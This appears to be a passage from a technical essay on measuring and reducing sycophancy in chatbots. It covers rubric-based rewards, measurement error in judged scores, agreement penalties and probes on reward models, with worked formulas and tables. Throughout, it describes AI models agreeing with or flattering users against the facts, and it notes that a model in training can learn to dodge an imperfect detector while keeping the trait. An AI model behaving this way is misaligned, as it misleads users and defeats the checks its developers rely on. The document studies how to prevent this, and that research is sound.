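However, exact rules do not always work better. In October 2026 Arena stopped using simple rules to detect failed commands in its tests of AI agents, because the rules flagged correct tests as failures and missed errors that piped commands had hidden. It now uses a language-model judge, but to measure performance, not as a covariate.

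### A reward built from judged scores

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, applied judged scores to sycophancy itself. They started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long description of how the models should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 rubric items, each with a definition and a scoring scale. The experiments used the 89 items that varied enough to be informative or that the researchers wanted to adjust. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores:

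$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{89}w_j\,g_j(x,y)$$

where $g_j$ is the score on item $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. To estimate the weights, a language model ranked several answers to each prompt by how well they followed the constitution. Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to rankings:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{l=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

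At each step, the next answer in the ranking beats all those that remain. The researchers did this separately with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored and ranked the answers, and the same model was later trained.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution in its prompt discourages it. The researchers could see and change this preference because it was a single number, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would be spread across millions of parameters.

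Their first version of the sycophancy item looked for praise, but praise can be deserved, so the revised item uses an experiment. The grader rewrites the prompt without the user's opinion, gets a fresh answer from the same model and compares the substance of the two answers, ignoring warmth and wording. It then records whether the original answer moved towards or away from what the user wanted to hear, and rates the size of the shift from 0 to 4. The fresh answer provides a neutral baseline, which many measures of sycophancy lack.

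The penalised reward is

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s\,\big(g_{\text{toward}}+g_{\text{away}}\big)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the original reward and $\lambda$ took the values 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and infinity. At infinity, the lowest sycophancy score wins and the reward only breaks ties. Including movement away from the user prevents an answer from scoring well by contradicting the user for the sake of it. Suppose someone says they like a poem that the model would otherwise rate 3 out of 5. The penalty then applies to a rating of 4 and also to a rating of 2.

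For the test, users asked for feedback on a text and said that they liked or disliked it. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights on 100 poems and mathematical solutions. For each of 1,000 more, they generated five answers that justified ratings from 1 to 5, and used the answer with the highest penalised reward as a training example. They then measured the framing gap, the average difference between the ratings given when the user liked the text and when the user disliked it.

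Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap in all three models. This held for new poems and mathematical solutions, and also for arguments, a type of text absent from training. At the stronger settings, the gap was smaller than in the other open and commercial models the researchers tested. Scores on a general knowledge test and an instruction-following test did not consistently decline as the penalty increased. Because a program reads the rating from the answer's last line, the result doesn't depend on trusting the grader that supplied the penalty. This is good evidence that a judged score can be accurate enough to reduce sycophancy, at least when the answer includes a rating.

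Some of the gap remained, and Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of it to grading errors. Even a very large penalty selects the more sycophantic of two answers if the grader gives it the lower score. One source of error is that the fresh answer is a single random sample. If the model would rate a poem 3 on one attempt and 4 on another, an answer that rates it 4 may or may not look sycophantic, depending on the sample. The researchers suggest averaging over several grading passes.

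The neutral value also has a drawback, because it protects the model's original judgement even when that judgement is wrong. Although a user's liking for a poem is weak evidence of its merit, their view of a medical symptom or a local custom may be good evidence, and a model that ignored it would give worse answers.

Restricting the reward to named scores can also limit how much bias a chatbot learns from preference data. In a second experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference data on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the chatbots, while chatbots trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric's scores could reflect that a recommendation depended on gender, but no item covered which gender benefited, so the rubric had little capacity to learn the stereotype. The same restriction prevents the reward from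 accounting for anything the rubric omits.

These experiments used the reward only to choose among fixed sets of answers. None of the models wrote new answers during training to raise its score, which would have been a harder test of the grader.

### What an imperfect score leaves behind

Random errors in the judged scores weaken the estimated effect of the trait in a regression, so the correction removes too little. We can derive the size of the shortfall by treating log-odds as observable and fitting them with a straight line, which is a reasonable approximation while effects are small.

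Let $c_i$ be how much more of the trait a model's answer $i$ has than the baseline's answer, and let $\delta$ be the average of $c_i$. The judge's preference for the model's answer, in log-odds, is

$$\ell_i=\theta+\varphi\,c_i$$

where $\theta$ is the model's true advantage and $\varphi$ is the effect of the trait on the judge. A separate grader measures the trait with random error $e_i$:

$$z_i=c_i+e_i\qquad\qquad\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

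The reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from the trait. If the errors are unrelated to the trait and to the judge's preference, a regression of $\ell$ on $z$ gives the slope

$$\hat\varphi=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}=\frac{\varphi\,\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}=\varphi\rho$$

The fitted line passes through the averages. Setting the trait to zero therefore leaves

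$$\hat\theta=(\theta+\varphi\delta)-\varphi\rho\,\delta=\theta+\varphi\delta(1-\rho)$$

With a token count, $\rho$ is 1 and the second term vanishes. With a judged score, a fraction $1-\rho$ of the bias stays in the corrected advantage. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline ($\theta=0$), its answers show 0.5 more of the trait on average, and the trait's effect is 1. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.5)\approx62\%$. If the judged score has a reliability of 0.6, the corrected win rate is $\sigma(0.2)\approx55\%$, when it should be 50%. Even with this imperfect score, the correction removes 60% of the bias in log-odds.

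The relevant reliability is the grader's reliability within a single model's answers, because variation within those answers determines the slope. It can be well below the reliability measured on a mixed test set. If the trait has a variance of 1 across answers from many models and the grader's errors have a variance of 0.25, the reliability is 0.8. If the trait's variance within one model's answers is only 0.375, the same error variance gives a reliability of 0.6.

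### When the grader is wrong about one model

A grader may also misjudge one model consistently, for example because it mistakes that model's polite phrasing for agreement, much as a change of style misled one scorer in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests. Let the grader over-rate the trait in the model's answers by a constant $\kappa$, so that $z_i=c_i+\kappa+e_i$. A constant doesn't affect the slope, but it raises the average score from $\delta$ to $\delta+\kappa$, and the correction subtracts more:

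$$\hat\theta=\theta+\varphi\delta(1-\rho)-\varphi\rho\kappa$$

In the example, $\kappa=0.5$ changes the result from 0.2 to −0.1 and the win rate from 55% to about 47.5%. The correction overshoots, so a model that is as good as the baseline now appears slightly worse.

| Reliability | No systematic error, $\kappa=0$ | Trait over-rated, $\kappa=0.5$ | Trait under-rated, $\kappa=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
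| 1.0 | 50.0% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.6 | 55.0% | 47.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.4 | 57.4% | 52.5% | 62.2% |

The correct win rate is 50% throughout. In the last column, the grader misses the model's excess entirely, so the correction does nothing. In the column for an over-rated trait, the most reliable grader gives the worst result because its low random error produces a steep slope, which the regression applies to an incorrect average score. Measures of consistency therefore can't show on their own whether a grader is safe to use in a correction.

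The errors might also be related to quality. If a grader rates better answers as more confident, as Hosking and colleagues suspected people do, strong models receive a positive $\kappa$ and the correction penalizes them for their quality. The slope also changes, because the scores now carry information about quality. A similar problem can arise when one language model both grades the trait and chooses the winner, because misreading an answer may affect both judgments. Gaebler and colleagues used the same model for both tasks when fitting their weights, which is a reason for caution about the exact values.

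### More data does not remove the error

The leftover term $\varphi\delta(1-\rho)$ doesn't depend on the sample size, so more votes only make the estimate more precise around the wrong value. Suppose the leftover advantage is 0.2 and the uncertainty in the slope is negligible. The standard error after $n$ near-even votes is about $2/\sqrt n$. This is 0.2 with 100 votes, so few people would take the advantage seriously, but it falls to 0.02 with 10,000 votes, which makes the false advantage look certain. Chatbot Arena had collected more than five million votes by February 2026.

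Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed how often controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder misleads researchers in psychology and neighbouring fields. In their opening example, swimming-pool deaths rise on days when shops sell more ice cream, because both depend on the temperature. They simulated 120 days of data and replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, which is typical of a single item on a psychological questionnaire. The correlation between ice cream and deaths fell from 0.49 to 0.33 when they controlled for the ratings, and to −0.02 when they controlled for the actual temperature. In 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a statistically significant but spurious link 92% of the time.

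They then calculated how often a predictor with no effect of its own would appear to have one, under several combinations of sample size and effect size. With an ordinary test, this should happen 5% of the time.

| Sample size | Correlation of confounder with predictor and outcome | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
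| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rate of mistakes rises down the table, although the confounder becomes weaker. At a given sample size, the rate is usually highest when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy measurements hide all effects, including the false one. Westfall and Yarkoni's conclusion applies to leaderboards, but their percentages don't carry over exactly. They assumed that the predictor was as unreliable as the confounder, whereas a leaderboard's predictor is the chatbot's identity, which the operator knows. A significant advantage after controlling for a judged trait may come entirely from the part of the trait that the grader failed to measure.

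Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error along with the effects. With several measurements of the trait, the researcher can estimate reliability from how well they agree. With only one, the researcher assumes a range of reliabilities and checks whether the conclusion holds across it. In the worked example without systematic error, the fitted slope is 0.6. Dividing it by the assumed reliability before applying the correction gives a win rate of 53% for a reliability of 0.8, 50% for 0.6 and 47.5% for 0.5. An honest researcher would report the whole range and conclude that the two models are too close to tell apart.

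Averaging several grading passes, as Gaebler and colleagues suggest, attacks the same problem from the other side. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ passes:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Five passes would raise a reliability of 0.6 to 0.88 and bring the corrected win rate from 55% to 51.5%. The formula assumes that errors in different passes are independent, but a grader that misreads a certain kind of sentence will probably misread it in all five passes, producing consistent but wrong scores.

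Neither remedy corrects for $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.5$, dividing the slope by the correct reliability moves the win rate from 47.5% to 37.8%, which is further from the true value. Detecting a systematic error requires a measurement from outside the grader.

### Correcting the grader with a hand-labelled sample

People could label the trait in a random subset of the answers. A small sample is too imprecise to replace the grader, but it can show how far the grader is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method that gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how the machine-learning model produces its predictions. For an average, the estimate is

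$$\hat\mu=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i}_{\text{grader's average}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j-z_j)}_{\text{correction from labels}}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers with only the grader's score and $n$ is the number that people have labelled as well. If the grader's average is 1.0 and its scores exceed people's by 0.5 on the labelled answers, the estimate is 0.5.

Correcting the average removes $\kappa$ but does not undo the weakening of the slope. The approach also works for the average of any function of the data, as *PERRY* (2025) explains in its summary of the method, and a linear regression is computed from such averages. In the example with $\kappa=0.5$, suppose the trait has a variance of 0.6 and the grader's random errors have a variance of 0.4. The average preference is 0.5.

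| Average over answers | From the grader's scores | Correction from labels | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trait squared | 2.00 | −1.15 | 0.85 |
| Trait × preference | 1.10 | −0.25 | 0.85 |

The slope is the covariance of trait and preference divided by the variance of the trait, and the intercept follows from it:

$$\hat\varphi=\frac{0.85-0.5\times0.5}{0.85-0.5^2}=1\qquad\qquad\hat\theta=0.5-1\times0.5=0$$

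The corrected win rate is 50%, as it should be. With real samples, each correction would have some sampling error, so the result would be close to 50%, with a confidence interval.

Design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), is a related method for social scientists who label texts with language models. It replaces each label with

$$\tilde c_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(c_i-\hat g_i)$$

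Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the trusted label from the grader's score and other features, $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text was chosen for labelling. If people label one text in ten, each error they find counts ten times, because each labelled text also represents nine that nobody checked. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), the method stays valid however biased the language model is, provided the researcher knows every $\pi_i$ and none is zero or close to it.

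The original method covers outcomes, but a leaderboard would use the judged trait as a covariate. The replaced values have the right average but vary much more than the true ones, so using them as a covariate would add noise and flatten the slope again. Instead, one has to correct each average that the regression uses, as in the table.

Evidence from social science suggests that the correction is worth making. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) compares regressions on ChatGPT's labels of interviews with regressions on experts' labels. For low educational ambition, the coefficient on refugee status was positive and significant with the experts' labels but negative and insignificant with ChatGPT's. The coefficient on having a male eldest child was insignificant with the experts' labels but significant with ChatGPT's. The labels were outcomes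 in this study too, and errors in a covariate have different effects, but ignoring them is no safer.

Even a small sample of trusted labels can help. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with only 25 trusted labels, design-based supervised learning produced confidence intervals that contained the true value more than 86% of the time in every labelling task tested. These tasks only required estimating how common a label was. If the grader is poor, the original form of prediction-powered inference can give wider intervals than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adapting to the quality of the predictions.

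A leaderboard would need more labels than this, because $\kappa$ can differ for every model. With the error variance in the example, 25 labels leave a standard error of about 0.13 in a model's average score, which corresponds to about three percentage points of win rate when $\varphi=1$. A hundred labels would halve that error. At a hundred labels each, the 120 models in the original length-controlled AlpacaEval regression would need 12,000 labels, and each new model would need another hundred.

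Both methods also assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under study, and design-based supervised learning was built for collections that are complete from the start. A leaderboard can meet these conditions because the answers exist before labelling begins. But a chatbot in training keeps producing new kinds of answers, so labels from last week's answers may be of little use for estimating this week's errors.

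### Who can supply a trusted label

These methods check the grader against human labels, which they treat as correct, but people often disagree about sycophancy. Averaging several people's labels reduces random disagreement, but if the labelers all mistake a warm tone for agreement, the corrected estimate will contain the same mistake.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes this requirement. The language model scores every text, two people label a random sample, and an expert decides the final labels for a random part of that sample. The expert's decisions are used to correct the two people's labels, and the corrected labels are used to correct the language model's scores. In simulations with 50,000 texts, people labelled about 5,000, and in two of the three main scenarios an expert reviewed about a quarter of those. The estimates had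 10% to 17% less error than estimates that used the expert's labels alone, as long as the two people's labels contained useful information. Like the earlier method, this one treats the judged trait as an outcome.

Judged scores still depend on whoever makes the final judgment. Chew and Williams define the true label of a subjective trait as the label the chosen review procedure would assign, and they state that whether the procedure captures the intended trait is a separate assumption. A developer who adopts this definition for sycophancy can correct a cheap grader until it matches an expensive panel, and the ranking would then be free of sycophancy as the panel understands it.

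The size of that concession varies by trait. On factual questions, the user's stated claim and a reference answer are enough to settle most cases. For ratings, a panel can be replaced by the method in Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, which is to ask the model many times with and without the user's opinion and measure the average change. This works only when the opinion can be removed from the prompt, and it measures a model's general tendency better than it measures any one answer.

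Expressed confidence may suit the panel approach best, because how confident an answer sounds depends on how readers hear it, and enough readers can establish that. Their average rating would still be a poor covariate if correct answers sounded more confident to them. A developer could check for this by having them rate pairs of answers that are worded the same except for the facts. Apparent effort is also an impression, so a panel could in principle define it, but the developer would first have to write a rating scale and show that readers use it consistently.

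We can't determine how much of $\varphi$ is bias just by improving the labels, and the same is true for length, even though tokens can be counted exactly. Even with perfect scores, an adjustment that compares chatbots at equal agreement would take credit away from a chatbot that agreed with users because they were right.

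## The case for detectors as penalties in training

A detector can also take the place of the token count while a chatbot trains. The linear length penalty subtracts $\lambda|y|$ from the reward, but the same formula works with any number that describes an answer. To discourage agreement, a developer could use

$$r_\lambda(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,A(x,y)$$

where $A(x,y)$ is a detector's estimate of how far the answer endorses the user's stance. The detector can be a classifier, a language-model judge or a linear probe, which is a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks the trait. If the detector is perfect, theory supplies the right size for the penalty. Experiments with real detectors have gone well for hedged answers and for feedback on poems, but badly for agreement on factual questions.

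### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues treat agreement as a yes-or-no trait, so $A$ is 1 if a response endorses the user's stance and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of the original model's responses to a prompt that agree, and let $\beta$ be the strength of optimisation, as before. The result depends on the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing responses and among the rest:

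$$m^1_\beta(x)=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\mid A=1\big]\qquad\qquad m^0_\beta(x)=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\mid A=0\big]$$

KL-regularised training changes the share of agreeing responses from $p$ to

$$\frac{p\,m^1_\beta}{p\,m^1_\beta+(1-p)\,m^0_\beta}$$

The share rises exactly when $m^1_\beta$ is larger than $m^0_\beta$, which is the earlier covariance condition applied to agreement. When optimisation is weak, this happens if agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

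If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, that lead in average reward equals the average log-odds with which they choose a response that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user. Averaging log-odds gives a lot of weight to rare but strong preferences. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses are each preferred to a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and is preferred only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet agreeing responses score 0.09 lower on average than corrections. How often raters prefer agreement is therefore not enough to predict what training will do.

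Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they told a language model to support the user in 64 responses and correct the user in another 64. They scored the responses with three public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

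The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. On the others, some of their preference for the response that supported the user may have been due to something other than agreement. A model told to support the user may also write in a more assertive or encouraging tone, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

They then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model's responses. As $N$ grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher on average, and less often on the others. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses, so this mainly shows that a tilt measured on one model's responses also appears in another model's. A chatbot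 trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

To stop the increase, Shapira and colleagues require that the trained chatbot agree with a mistaken user no more often than the original model did. Many chatbots would meet this condition, including the untrained one. They choose the one closest, in KL divergence, to the chatbot that ordinary training would have produced. A developer can obtain it by adding a penalty on agreement to ordinary training, with the weight

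$$\lambda^{*}(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac1\beta\log\frac{m^1_\beta(x)}{m^0_\beta(x)}\right\}$$

The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, which turns $m^1_\beta$ into $e^{-\beta\lambda}m^1_\beta$. Setting this equal to $m^0_\beta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the formula. If the reward already favours correction, the logarithm is negative and the penalty is zero. Because the penalty scales all agreeing responses by the same factor, it doesn't change the ranking among them or the ranking among corrections.

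Suppose 30% of the original model's responses agree with a mistaken user, agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction, and $\beta=2$. The ratio $m^1_\beta/m^0_\beta$ is then $e^{2\times0.5}\approx2.72$. Without a penalty, the share of agreeing responses rises to

$$\frac{0.3\times2.72}{0.3\times2.72+0.7}\approx54\%$$

The formula gives a penalty of $\tfrac12\ln 2.72=0.5$, which restores the share to 30%. The penalty equals the unearned reward, as expected when every agreeing response has the same lead.

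The guarantee stops training from adding to the original model's 30% but does not reduce it. The penalty also applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, so a developer has to identify those prompts as well as detect agreement.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty that keeps agreement at its original level on average. Agreement can still differ widely between prompts. Suppose agreement earns 1.0 more reward on half the prompts and nothing extra on the other half, with the other numbers unchanged. A penalty of about 0.6 keeps average agreement at 30%, but agreement is 49% on the first half and 11% on the second.

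Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their penalty, and they describe this part of their work as theoretical. They think a reliable agreement detector would make sycophancy fairly easy to reduce, but they expect making the detector reliable to be the main difficulty, partly because a response can softly endorse a stance while sounding neutral.

### When the detector misses some agreement

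Suppose the detector in the example misses 40% of agreeing responses, perhaps because they endorse the user's view without using words like "you're right". The responses it catches lose their advantage, but the missed ones keep theirs. Of the original model's responses, 18% are agreement that the detector catches and 12% are agreement that it misses. After training with the penalty of 0.5, the share of agreeing responses is

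$$\frac{0.18+0.12\times2.72}{0.18+0.12\times2.72+0.7}\approx42\%$$

This is lower than 54%, but well above the 30% that a perfect detector would give. The kind of agreement that the detector misses has also grown from 40% to 64% of all agreement. A developer who relied on the detector to monitor progress would think agreement had fallen from 18% of responses to 15%, when it had risen from 30% to 42%.

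The error matters more as optimisation gets stronger:

| Strength of optimisation, $\beta$ | Agreement without a penalty | Agreement with a perfect detector | Agreement when the detector misses 40% | Missed kind as a share of all agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 30% | 35% | 52% |
| 2 | 54% | 30% | 42% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 30% | 70% | 89% |
| 10 | 98% | 30% | 96% | 99% |

At $\beta=10$ the penalty makes almost no difference. In a leaderboard regression, random measurement error leaves a fixed fraction of the bias in place, but here that fraction grows with $\beta$.

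A larger penalty helps only up to a point. At $\beta=2$, even an infinite penalty leaves agreement at 32%, all of it agreement that the detector misses. False alarms make the results worse. If the detector also flags 10% of corrections, for example because they are politely worded, agreement ends at 44% with the original penalty of 0.5, and polite corrections fall from 10% of all corrections to 4%.

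This arithmetic assumes that training only changes how often the chatbot writes responses it could already write, and that the detector's error rate for each kind of response stays the same. But the chatbot can also learn to avoid the detector's penalty while keeping the trait.

### A probe for sycophantic feedback

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a penalty of this form using a probe on the reward model's activations. The probe is a single-layer classifier trained on responses labelled as sycophantic or not. The sycophancy score $S$ is the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability. It is positive for responses that look sycophantic and negative for the others, and the penalised reward is $r-\lambda S$.

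To choose $\lambda$, they had a chatbot write 32 pieces of feedback on each of a set of poems, and compared how much the scores and the rewards varied:

$$\lambda\cdot\mathbb E[\sigma_S]=0.75\cdot\mathbb E[\sigma_r]$$

Here $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the score and the reward among the responses to one poem. If the standard deviation is typically 2 for scores and 1 for rewards, $\lambda$ is 0.375. The rule keeps the penalty from outweighing the original reward, but it does not estimate how much of the reward is bias, so it would add a penalty even if the reward model had no preference for sycophancy.

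For the test, the chatbot gave feedback on 300 poems under three conditions: the user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. Papadatos and Freedman counted how often the feedback was more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user gave no opinion, and subtracted how often it was more positive when the user disliked the poem than when the user gave no opinion. This gap is near zero for a chatbot that ignores the user's opinion and 100 percentage points for one that always follows it.

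As best-of-N selection increased to 32 samples, the gap widened with the original rewards from UltraRM, a public 13-billion-parameter reward model, but narrowed with the penalised rewards. The probe supplied the penalty and GPT-4 judged the outcome, so the improvement was not just a better score on the measure used to select the chatbot's responses.

However, the gap does not measure the quality of the feedback. A chatbot that gave every poem the same lukewarm review would score close to zero. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off between control and performance to future work. They also note that probes can be brittle and that their method requires access to the reward model's activations. Best-of-N with at most 32 samples is also a less demanding test of a detector than training is.

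### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues used probes to change the reward model itself. They tested five: three from the developer Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. To find the direction for length, they ran long and short correct answers to the same questions through the reward model. For each answer they recorded $\mathbf h$, the vector of features from which the reward model calculates its score. The probe is the difference between the two group averages, scaled to length one:

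$$\mathbf p=\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{long}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{short}}}{\big\|\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{long}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{short}}\big\|}$$

They then removed the part of every answer's features that lies along this direction:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{null}}=\mathbf h-\alpha\,(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

With $\alpha=1$, the strength they used for every trait except stated confidence, nothing along the direction remains.

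This is closely related to a penalty. If the final layer is linear, so that $r=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h$ plus a constant, the new reward is

$$r_{\text{null}}=r-\alpha\,(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf p)\,(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)$$

The term $\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h$ is the probe's score for the answer, and $\alpha(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf p)$ replaces $\lambda$, so the size of the penalty depends on how much the reward model relies on the direction. If a long answer has a probe score of 3, a short one has a score of 1, and $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf p$ is 0.2, removing the direction lowers the long answer's reward by 0.6 and the short one's by 0.2. If $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf p$ is −0.2, the reward model penalises long answers, and removing the direction raises the two rewards by 0.6 and 0.2.

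The reward models needed corrections in both directions. The table shows how often each model scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one on grade-school math problems, before and after the removal.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
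| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% came from a preference for length, since it did no better than guessing when the answers were similar in length. The four newer models penalised verbosity. Removing the direction recovered much of what they had lost on long answers, although the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

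The length direction also helped, on average, in best-of-N selection from 64 candidates. On mathematics problems held out from the probe, the average size of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. For AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers built a new probe from answers to similar prompts. The length-controlled win rate against the unmodified reward model's choices was above 50% for four of the five reward models and 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. These tests did not show whether other biases had grown as length bias fell.

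To measure position bias, the researchers moved the correct answer between the four places in a multiple-choice list. The standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics questions across these positions fell from 27.7 percentage points to 4.3 after the correction. The newer models improved less, and some did not improve at all.

### Hedging and stated confidence

Hedging is a better test than length or list position of whether detectors can replace a direct count, because a program can already measure the other two. Fein and colleagues built the hedging probe from pairs of answers that were identical except that one opened with a hedge. The five reward models they tested lost between 9 and 31 percentage points of accuracy when a correct answer contained a hedge. Removing the direction found by the probe cut that loss to less than 2 points, and two of the models gained slightly.

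The results for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, show the change in more detail:

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| Direct right answer beats hedged right answer, where the reward model ranks the unhedged answers correctly | 99.7% | 65.4% |
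| Direct right answer beats hedged right answer, where it ranks them incorrectly | 98.6% | 33.7% |

The last two rows are surprisingly good, because a correction that only stopped hedging from affecting the reward would bring both to around 50%. Instead, the reward model usually scored direct answers higher on questions it could answer and hedged answers higher on questions it couldn't. A plausible explanation is that its scores already contained some information about which answers were likely to be right, but a much larger bias against all hedging had hidden it. The same pattern appeared in the other reward models, though not on every set of questions.

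The probe came from one stock phrase, which the tests above also used. But it had some effect on ordinary text too. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the correction changed the preferred response in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses at 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, up from 2.40 for the ones they replaced.

Stated confidence was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally it would prefer "high" on questions it could answer and "low" on the others. They measured this with a Spearman correlation:

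| Reward model | No removal | Half, $\alpha=0.5$ | Full, $\alpha=1$ | Excess, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models. In the Llama models, the direction apparently carried useful information as well as bias. Developers would have to tune $\alpha$ for each reward model on questions with known answers, much as they would tune a length penalty.

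None of the corrections reduced general accuracy much. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the statistical test rules out only a loss of five points or more, and the gap between the first and fifth reward models on that leaderboard is about five points.

### Agreement on factual questions

For agreement, Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an answer and built the probe from responses that accepted or rejected it. They first measured the bias on questions that each reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. The reward models endorsed the user's suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases when it was wrong and in 60% to nearly 100% when it was right.

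They then removed the agreement direction and measured two rates. The cave rate is how often a wrong suggestion overturns a ranking that the reward model had right. The help rate is how often a correct suggestion fixes one that it had wrong. Averaging their four sets of questions equally gives:

| Reward model | Cave rate | Help rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
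| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

In every row, the help rate fell by more than the cave rate. In some cases that the averages don't show, the cave rate rose. On mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's cave rate rose from 76% to 89%, while its help rate fell from 96% to 28%.

Reducing the user's influence on a reward model unavoidably loses some help. A reward model that was completely unaffected by the user would never cave, but it would never benefit from a correct suggestion either. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often users are right when the reward model is wrong. The more serious failure is that cave rates stayed so high, because the probe left most of the user's harmful influence in place while removing much of the useful influence.

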